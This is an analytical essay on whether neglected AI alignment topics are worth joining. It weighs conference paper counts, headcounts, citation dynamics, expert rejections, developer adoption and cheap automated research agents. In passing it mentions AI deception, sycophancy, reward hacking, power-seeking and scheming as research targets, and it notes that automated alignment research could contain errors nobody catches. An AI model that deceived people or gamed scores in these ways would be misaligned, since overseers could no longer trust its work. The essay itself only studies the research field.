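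Conference counts are unreliable for the smallest topics. Silva finds 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations in six years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), which sorts a single year's work into research agendas, lists 34 papers on evaluating capabilities, 13 on evaluating autonomy and 6 on evaluating knowledge of weapons, or 53 if none appears twice. The review also includes preprints and online posts, and its categories are wider. Silva leaves out preprints, workshops, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where papers introducing new tests of models might well appear. A topic with two papers in Silva's table may therefore have many people working on it.

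The same review estimates how many people work on each agenda, but only in wide ranges. For chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour), it gives 17 papers and between 10 and 100 full-time people. If returns are logarithmic, a newcomer's marginal value is ten times as high with 10 people on the agenda as with 100.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts people by organisation. It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and that another 500 worked on non-technical subjects such as governance, up from about 100. The estimate covers the organisations its author could find that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it. A reader replied that it probably misses dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work.

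Technical staff doubled in three years, while the number of safety papers at the conferences rose eightfold in two. The 600 people could hardly have become that much more productive, so much of the growth in papers probably came from people the headcount leaves out. It could easily miss a professor who spends a third of her time on interpretability at a university with no safety centre.

The field has roughly 600 people if one counts only staff at dedicated organisations, but counting authors gives far higher numbers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 9,634 authors whose papers matched only its safety keywords, 1,233 had two or more papers in the collection.

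### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate research on AI safety is from research on AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community or the other. They used co-authorship rather than citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence.

Among safety researchers, 73.5% of collaborations are with other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers, 68.2% are with other ethics researchers. Both figures are lower than the overall share of collaborations within a community, because a collaboration between the two communities counts once in the overall figure but is included in both communities' own figures. The two groups are of similar size, so about half of all collaborations would stay within a community by chance. More than 85% of the connections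 between the two communities come from 5% of papers.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classifies how papers on AI ethics and AI safety treat the other field and finds that 95.4% do not engage with it. Among papers that do mention the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers confront it directly.

The separation matters for finding neglected topics because the two communities sometimes work on the same problem under different names. Roytburg and Miller's examples are interpretability, which overlaps with what ethics researchers call transparency, and scalable oversight, which overlaps with accountability. A safety researcher who finds nobody working on a question may have searched only one of the two literatures.

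### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It counts 383 company papers and 795 university papers on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly focus on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities.

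Company papers also receive most of the attention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Across all research on generative AI, company papers average 78 citations and university papers 22. Strauss and colleagues find that the companies' papers are still much more likely to reach the top 1% by citations after controlling for topic. The advantage could come from better research, fame, or access to models that outsiders want to read about. A newcomer who judges a topic by its most-cited papers will mostly see what companies have chosen to publish.

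Companies and universities both publish little on some questions about AI in everyday use. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, Strauss and colleagues count only 6 company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural problems, including flattery of users, persuasion and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score a model's performance). But they searched titles and abstracts for particular words, so they would have missed a paper that describes flattery in other terms.

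### Why neglect is hard to measure

A topic can look empty because relevant work goes by another name. Roytburg and Miller count robustness, verification and explainability as safety, while Silva mostly puts them in other categories. Of the 1,882 papers in both studies that Roytburg and Miller call safety, Silva's first-stage model classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. Both definitions are reasonable, but someone using Silva's would miss most of the research that Roytburg and Miller call safety.

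Laboratories also do work they never publish. Strauss and colleagues see signs that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Companies also have records of how people use their products, so they may know a great deal about the everyday failures they publish so little about. So an outsider could spend a year on a question that a company's staff have already answered.

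Databases have gaps even for published work. The open database that Strauss and colleagues use contains no Anthropic papers, so they had to collect those from the company's website. Their data also lack the citations of OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper has about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI research in their table. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out the online forums where some alignment researchers do much of their writing. Conference counts may understate the size of agent foundations for the same reason.

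Counting academics whose work is partly relevant can change estimates of the field's size more than anything else. Around 2020, lists of people working on alignment contained about a hundred active researchers, while one rough estimate put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000. If 1% of the academics' work bore on alignment, and was a fifth as useful as work aimed directly at the problem, it would have equalled the work of about 170 to 200 dedicated researchers, more than the whole recognised field. Sceptics replied that people trying to do something else seldom help with the hardest parts of alignment. If adjacent work were only a fiftieth as useful, the academics would have added the equivalent of about 20 people. Nobody has measured this discount, and it probably differs between topics. Companies and universities will do some work on robustness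 anyway because it has obvious uses outside alignment, whereas few people would study scheming except to work on alignment.

Finally, the counts go out of date quickly, as the number of safety papers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Someone starting a three-year project needs to know how many people will work on the topic during those years, but last year's papers mostly reflect decisions researchers made at least a year earlier.

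### Where the field falls on Chu and Evans's scale

Chu and Evans found that, within individual subjects, the correlation between one year's citation ranking and the next rose by 0.09 for each tenfold increase in papers. At that rate, the 38-fold (10^1.58) growth in safety papers since 2020 would raise the correlation by about 0.14.

This prediction is weak. Safety had only 34 papers in 2020, far fewer than the smallest fields in Chu and Evans's main comparisons, and fewer even than the 50 papers on their list of most-cited work. The two studies also define a field differently. Chu and Evans use subject categories that the Web of Science assigns to whole journals, so each field includes everything those journals publish. Silva's safety papers are individual papers that a model selected from ten conferences. The field would be larger if it included safety papers from journals, workshops and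 preprint servers, or if safety were defined more broadly.

A more basic problem is that safety may be the wrong field to measure. Chu and Evans's explanation depends on how many new papers compete for the same readers. About 97% of Silva's safety papers appear at the general conferences on machine learning and language processing, where they compete with all the other papers. The relevant field size could therefore be closer to 20,160 papers a year than to 1,282. The line through Chu and Evans's unadjusted figures gives a correlation between successive rankings of about 0.28 for a field of 1,282 papers and about 0.57 for a field of 20,160. The predicted rise in the correlation since 2020 would be 0.04 instead of 0.14, because the conferences as a whole grew only 2.9-fold.

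If the relevant field is machine learning, researchers who work on tiny alignment topics face much the same competition for readers as those who work on popular ones. An agent foundations paper at a large conference is one of thousands that attendees could read. If the paper appears on a forum that a few hundred specialists follow closely, the relevant field could be smaller than any that Chu and Evans studied.

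Growth may distort citation counts more than size does. The number of safety papers grew from 160 in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025. If safety papers cited only safety papers from two years earlier, the 2023 papers would have eight times as many citations on average as they would in a field of constant size. Under the same assumption, the factor for the conferences as a whole would be 1.9. The average safety paper from 2023 would therefore have over four times as many citations as the average conference paper from that year, even if the two were equally good and had equally long reference lists. Safety papers actually cite plenty of other work, so the true gap must be smaller. Still, high citation counts in a topic that has just grown eightfold are weak evidence that its papers are unusually valuable.

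## Whether neglect predicts the value of work on an alignment topic

The finding that large fields renew their ideas slowly may seem to imply that neglected alignment topics offer outsized impact. Getting from one to the other takes several steps:

1. New papers in large fields are less likely to join the canon or to replace older work.
2. The size of the field causes this.
3. The same is true of topics within a field.
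4. Papers that gain more citations, or that replace older work, are more useful.
5. If the average paper does better on a small topic, one more researcher also does more good there.
6. A pattern found in science between 1960 and 2014 also applies to alignment research today.

### Testing the steps

The evidence that field size is the cause is weak. Random noise in small citation counts could explain much of the difference in turnover between fields, and longer reference lists could explain much of the difference in disruption. Nobody has tested the effect by shrinking a field. The closest to an experiment is the study of eminent scientists who died, but each death removed a dominant figure from a subfield, which is not the same as making the subfield smaller.

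A pattern that holds between fields may also not hold between topics within a field. Suppose 9% of papers in a small field are highly disruptive, compared with 1% in a large one. The disruptive papers in the large field could still come mostly from popular topics, because those topics have a famous work to displace. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the most disruptive of the highly cited papers stay close in topic to their most-cited source. In addition, a researcher who moves from a popular alignment topic to a small one but publishes at the same conferences faces as many competing papers as before.

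Citations are an especially poor guide to usefulness in alignment, because many of the people who could apply the results work at a few AI companies. If engineers there adopt a method for spotting deceptive behaviour and never write about it, their use of it adds no citations to the original paper. Citations can also come from people with no interest in alignment, who may cite a paper on making chatbots follow instructions thousands of times.

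Averages also don't show who did the groundbreaking work. If the founder of a topic writes one groundbreaking paper and nine other people each write a routine follow-up, one paper in ten is groundbreaking, but an eleventh researcher should expect to write a routine follow-up.

Applying the evidence from past science to alignment raises two problems. Some alignment researchers believe their results will matter only if they arrive before AI systems become far more capable than people. If so, a discovery made on a neglected topic in twenty years could be worth nothing, however original it is. Alignment is also a young field, so the square-root curve may fit it better than the logarithmic one. That would cut the advantage of a 10-person topic over a 300-person one from 30-fold to about 5.5-fold.

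If each of the six steps had an independent 70% chance of being right, all six would be right only about 12% of the time. Neglected topics could still be a good choice, but the case for them would have to rest on diminishing returns and on what people know about alignment itself.

### The case that popular topics are the wrong ones

AE Studio, a company with an alignment research team, has made pursuing neglected approaches its main research strategy. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a directory of research agendas, estimates that about 15 full-time people work on it.

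Part of the company's case comes from *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through the forum LessWrong. Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations, and least about theoretical work. Yet they generally did not think that the field was on track to solve alignment, or that its current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour interpretability and evaluations because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. They call these areas "something of a local optimum", meaning a position that any small change makes worse, although a better one may exist further away.

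The survey supports only part of this argument. People who doubt that current methods will succeed may expect neglected ones to do even worse, and respondents rated theoretical approaches as less promising. Their view that coverage is poor better supports trying something new. However, the respondents were volunteers, and AE Studio, which is seeking funders for this kind of work, wrote both the questions and the interpretation.

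AE Studio also argues that although each neglected approach may be unlikely to matter, trying enough of them makes it much more likely that one will. If 20 approaches each have an independent 2% chance of success, there is a 33% chance that at least one succeeds. But the approaches may share a weakness, such as developers never being willing to adopt them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a shared weakness makes them all fail, and that otherwise each has an independent 20% chance of success. Each approach still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 10%.

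Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, gives a harsher account of why some topics are popular. He compares alignment researchers to a drunk who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, two newcomers each spend a few months on a problem. One looks for a way to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. The other works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge, and soon has small but visible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The funders can see that he is making progress, but not whether it helps to solve alignment. Over time, the field fills with people working on problems where progress is easy. Wentworth adds that many newcomers who notice a hard problem see no way to start, turn back to an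 easier one and then find a reason for the switch.

Nate Soares had earlier reviewed the research proposals of the time and also concluded that they neglect a central difficulty. He expects that at some point a system's capabilities will suddenly extend to new situations while its alignment does not.

Wentworth assumes, without trying to prove it, that most researchers are looking in the wrong place. He grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replies that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. Newcomers who leave a problem because they cannot make progress on it may be using their time well.

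Wentworth's position also supports neglected topics less than it seems to. In the comments he largely exempts interpretability, the largest safety topic in Silva's count, from his criticism, and says it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time. So he does not object to a topic merely because it is popular. He also thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. If he is right, a neglected hard topic is a good choice for people at that level, but most others would probably end up like the newcomer who left.

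### Work that pays only when complete, and work that does harm

The argument from diminishing returns assumes that partial progress is worth something. Some alignment work, such as a proof that a training method cannot produce a deceptive model, may be useful only when it is complete. Suppose the proof takes 100 person-years and is useful only if it arrives within five years. Ten people would supply only 50 person-years by then, and adding an eleventh would make no difference because the proof would still be unfinished. *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (Broi) challenges the assumption of diminishing returns in effective altruism research more generally.

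But people rarely know beforehand how much work a problem needs, and this uncertainty can restore diminishing returns. If the proof is equally likely to need any amount of work from 0 to 2,000 person-years, one more person raises the chance of finishing within five years by 0.25 percentage points, whether 10 or 300 people are already working on it, so neglect makes no difference. Suppose instead that the amount is equally likely to be in the ones, tens, hundreds or thousands of person-years, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. One more person then raises the chance by about 1 percentage point in a group of ten and by 0.036 points in a group of 300, nearly the same 30-fold difference as before. Uncertainty over several orders of magnitude seems more realistic for open problems in alignment, which weakens this objection.

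*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* defends the usual formula of importance, tractability and neglectedness by arguing that it does not require diminishing returns. The formula works with any returns curve, including one that starts low because early effort goes into set-up. This is true, but this defence makes headcounts less useful, because someone who knows only how many people work on a topic cannot tell what shape the curve has or where the topic is on it.

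Some work may also do harm. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and so helped the leading companies race towards more powerful systems in the name of safety. Neglect increases harm as much as it increases good. If 60% of the results on a topic do good and 40% do equal harm, the net value is a fifth of what it would be if they all did good. If more than half do harm, joining the topic of ten people is 30 times worse than joining an equally harmful topic of 300. A defender of neglected topics could answer that the companies eagerly took up the work the essay criticises, but would probably ignore an obscure result, good or bad.

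### When better-informed people have passed a topic over

The 30-fold comparison assumed that both topics had the same k, the constant for how much a topic matters and how tractable it is. Under logarithmic returns, a newcomer adds more value to a topic of 10 people than to one of 300 as long as the smaller topic's k is more than a thirtieth of the larger's. If the two topics matter equally, the smaller one is the better choice unless it is less than a thirtieth as tractable. Tractability can vary by more than that, and people who know more than the newcomer may have avoided the smaller topic because it is so hard to make progress on.

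To see the effect, split k into s, the part that a newcomer can judge, and u, the part that only better-informed people know about. The newcomer's expected marginal value on a topic of N people is then

(s + E[u | N]) / N

where E[u | N] is the average of u among topics with N people. If others chose their topics at random, this average would be zero for topics of every size, and small topics would keep their full advantage. If others chose well, the average would be lower for small topics. If everyone were fully informed and had the newcomer's values, it would cancel the advantage completely.

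Suppose a small topic has a 20% chance of being good, with the same k as the popular topic, and an 80% chance of being poor, with a k one hundredth as large. A newcomer would add 30 times as much on the small topic as on the popular one if the small topic is good, and 0.3 times as much if it is poor. Suppose also that an expert who examines such topics rejects 30% of the good ones and 90% of the poor ones. The table shows how the expected value of joining the small topic, relative to joining the popular one, changes as independent experts reject the small topic.

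| Experts who rejected the topic | Chance that it is good | Expected value, logarithmic returns | Expected value, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None has looked | 20% | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With logarithmic returns, the small topic is still slightly better than the alternative after two rejections, but a third makes it worse. With square-root returns, it becomes the worse choice after a single rejection.

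A topic's small size is mild evidence that an expert has rejected it. Suppose an expert has examined half of all such topics, and a topic stays small unless an expert examines and approves it. A small topic with an unknown history then has a 15% chance of being good, and its expected value under logarithmic returns falls from 6.2 to 4.6.

The reasons for a rejection matter as much as the number of experts. If experts avoid topics that produce no paper within a year, as Wentworth's account suggests, they may reject good and poor topics equally often. Their rejections would then leave the chance that the topic is good at 20%. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, gives a more informative reason for doubting Paul Christiano's attempt to solve alignment through mathematical arguments. It points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment rather than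 theory. If ten people reject a topic for this one reason, they should count as roughly one expert, because they are all wrong if the reason is wrong.

Experts also overlook good work. A commenter on Wentworth's post recalls that an early paper on how language models improve with scale went almost unnoticed, although it now looks like one of the most important in AI. The best topics for a newcomer are therefore those that few people work on for reasons unrelated to their value, such as slow publication, a lack of commercial uses, or benefits that most people care about less than the newcomer does.

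### Topics that grew and topics that stayed small

Two well-known alignment topics started small. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons between short video clips. People made these comparisons in less than an hour. Other researchers had already studied learning from preferences, mostly on simpler tasks. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and versions of the method became standard among developers.

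The other is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, which traced how an image classifier builds a car detector from detectors for parts such as wheels and windows. Three years later, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* described the topic as "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field". Silva's count for interpretability and monitoring, which covers much more than mechanistic work, grew more than twentyfold between 2020 and 2025.

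Neither topic was neglected in every sense. Both teams worked at leading AI companies, with money and computing power that few researchers have, and studied the type of model that the rest of AI was already using. Interpretability was already a large part of the small safety field in 2020.

A topic's growth also doesn't prove that it was valuable. AE Studio argues that training on human preferences shapes how a model behaves without aligning the underlying model. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into separate concepts, did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests. Both topics may still turn out to be worth the effort, but we can't tell that from the number of papers on them.

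Looking back from successful topics also makes small topics seem more promising than they are, because every large topic was once small. Suppose 40 small topics existed in 2017 and two of them grew large. Every large topic today would have begun small, but someone choosing at random from the 40 in 2017 would have had only a 5% chance of picking one that grew large.

Agent foundations, by contrast, stayed small while the rest of the field grew. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered the topic. According to a commenter on Wentworth's post, many people took MIRI's later pessimism to mean that every approach of this kind was doomed. The commenter, whom MIRI once supported, still considers the topic's broad goals essential, but criticises MIRI for poor organisation and for paying too little attention to earlier research. If the commenter is right, the topic's small size mostly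 reflects one organisation's difficulties and should count as one rejection of the topic instead of many.

Another commenter argues that persisting with a doomed approach or an irrelevant problem has probably done as much damage as choosing easy problems, and cites the leading alignment researchers of 2018, many of whose agendas have made little progress since. A researcher on a neglected topic may be especially likely to persist too long, because few others know the topic well enough to tell them to stop.

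Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because researchers who give up on a topic often publish nothing about it. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of research agendas, notes that the field has no common knowledge of what people have abandoned and why. The next person may therefore repeat the same attempt. A short account of why an approach failed could save them a year, even if nobody ever cites it.

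### Whether developers would use the result

Much alignment research helps only if the companies that build AI systems use it. Suppose a method that fits into companies' existing training has a 30% chance of adoption, and one that needs a completely different kind of model has a 1% chance. That difference would cancel a 30-fold advantage from neglect. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly argues that anyone who expects very advanced AI within about five years should work within current methods, because the industry will not adopt a new paradigm quickly.

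A deadline matters less than this suggests if the neglected work would fit current systems. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that it becomes too late for new results to help. A result that takes five years to reach products, as learning from preferences did, would have a 44% chance of arriving in time, and one that takes two years would have a 72% chance. The slower topic loses about two fifths of its value relative to the faster one. If the yearly chance is 30%, it loses about two thirds, a threefold reduction that is still far smaller than a 30-fold advantage.

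AE Studio tries to solve the adoption problem by looking for methods that improve both alignment and capability, called "negative alignment taxes" in the directory of research agendas. Developers would have commercial reasons to use such methods. Learning from preferences spread this way, because it made chatbots more useful. But these methods also speed up AI development, the harm that *What just happened?* describes. Work on them may also have less counterfactual impact, because companies have their own reasons to look for them. A method with no commercial use is more likely to stay neglected unless a newcomer works on it, but it needs another route into products, such as regulation.

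### When research labour is cheap

Headcounts measure effort well only if people do most of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents that searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. Chen et al. chose ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a model's scores on several benchmarks without damaging its general abilities.

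The best methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

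The costs are more relevant to neglect. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, the same as 6.4 hours of a researcher's time, plus the computing power for training. At these prices, a topic with ten people may not be neglected. If each of them runs agents that do as much work as another 29 researchers, the topic gets the effort of 300 people, and a newcomer without agents adds only k/300. A neglected topic with good benchmarks could become crowded within a week without anyone new joining it.

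Unusual approaches may stay neglected even when AI agents make research labour cheap. The agents tended to converge on methods from the dominant literature. 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used one basic approach, and 95% of those on power-seeking used a different one. Chen and colleagues also ran two agents that accepted a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two cases cannot show whether unusual approaches work better on average, but agents make the experiment cheap enough to repeat on many more problems.

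Agents also need a benchmark to optimise against, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have one. Someone who builds a reliable test for one of these failures could therefore attract a large amount of automated work within days. In the earlier example of set-up work, the first researcher's effort was worthwhile only if four more people followed, but here the followers could be agents.

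Progress on other topics may not be measurable at all. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that its agents had outperformed human researchers on a more open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, but success on that problem is still measurable. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment also involves many vaguely defined tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A topic might then have hundreds of automated papers and only five people able to check them. It would look crowded by paper count, but a sixth person who could find the errors might add more than another hundred agents.
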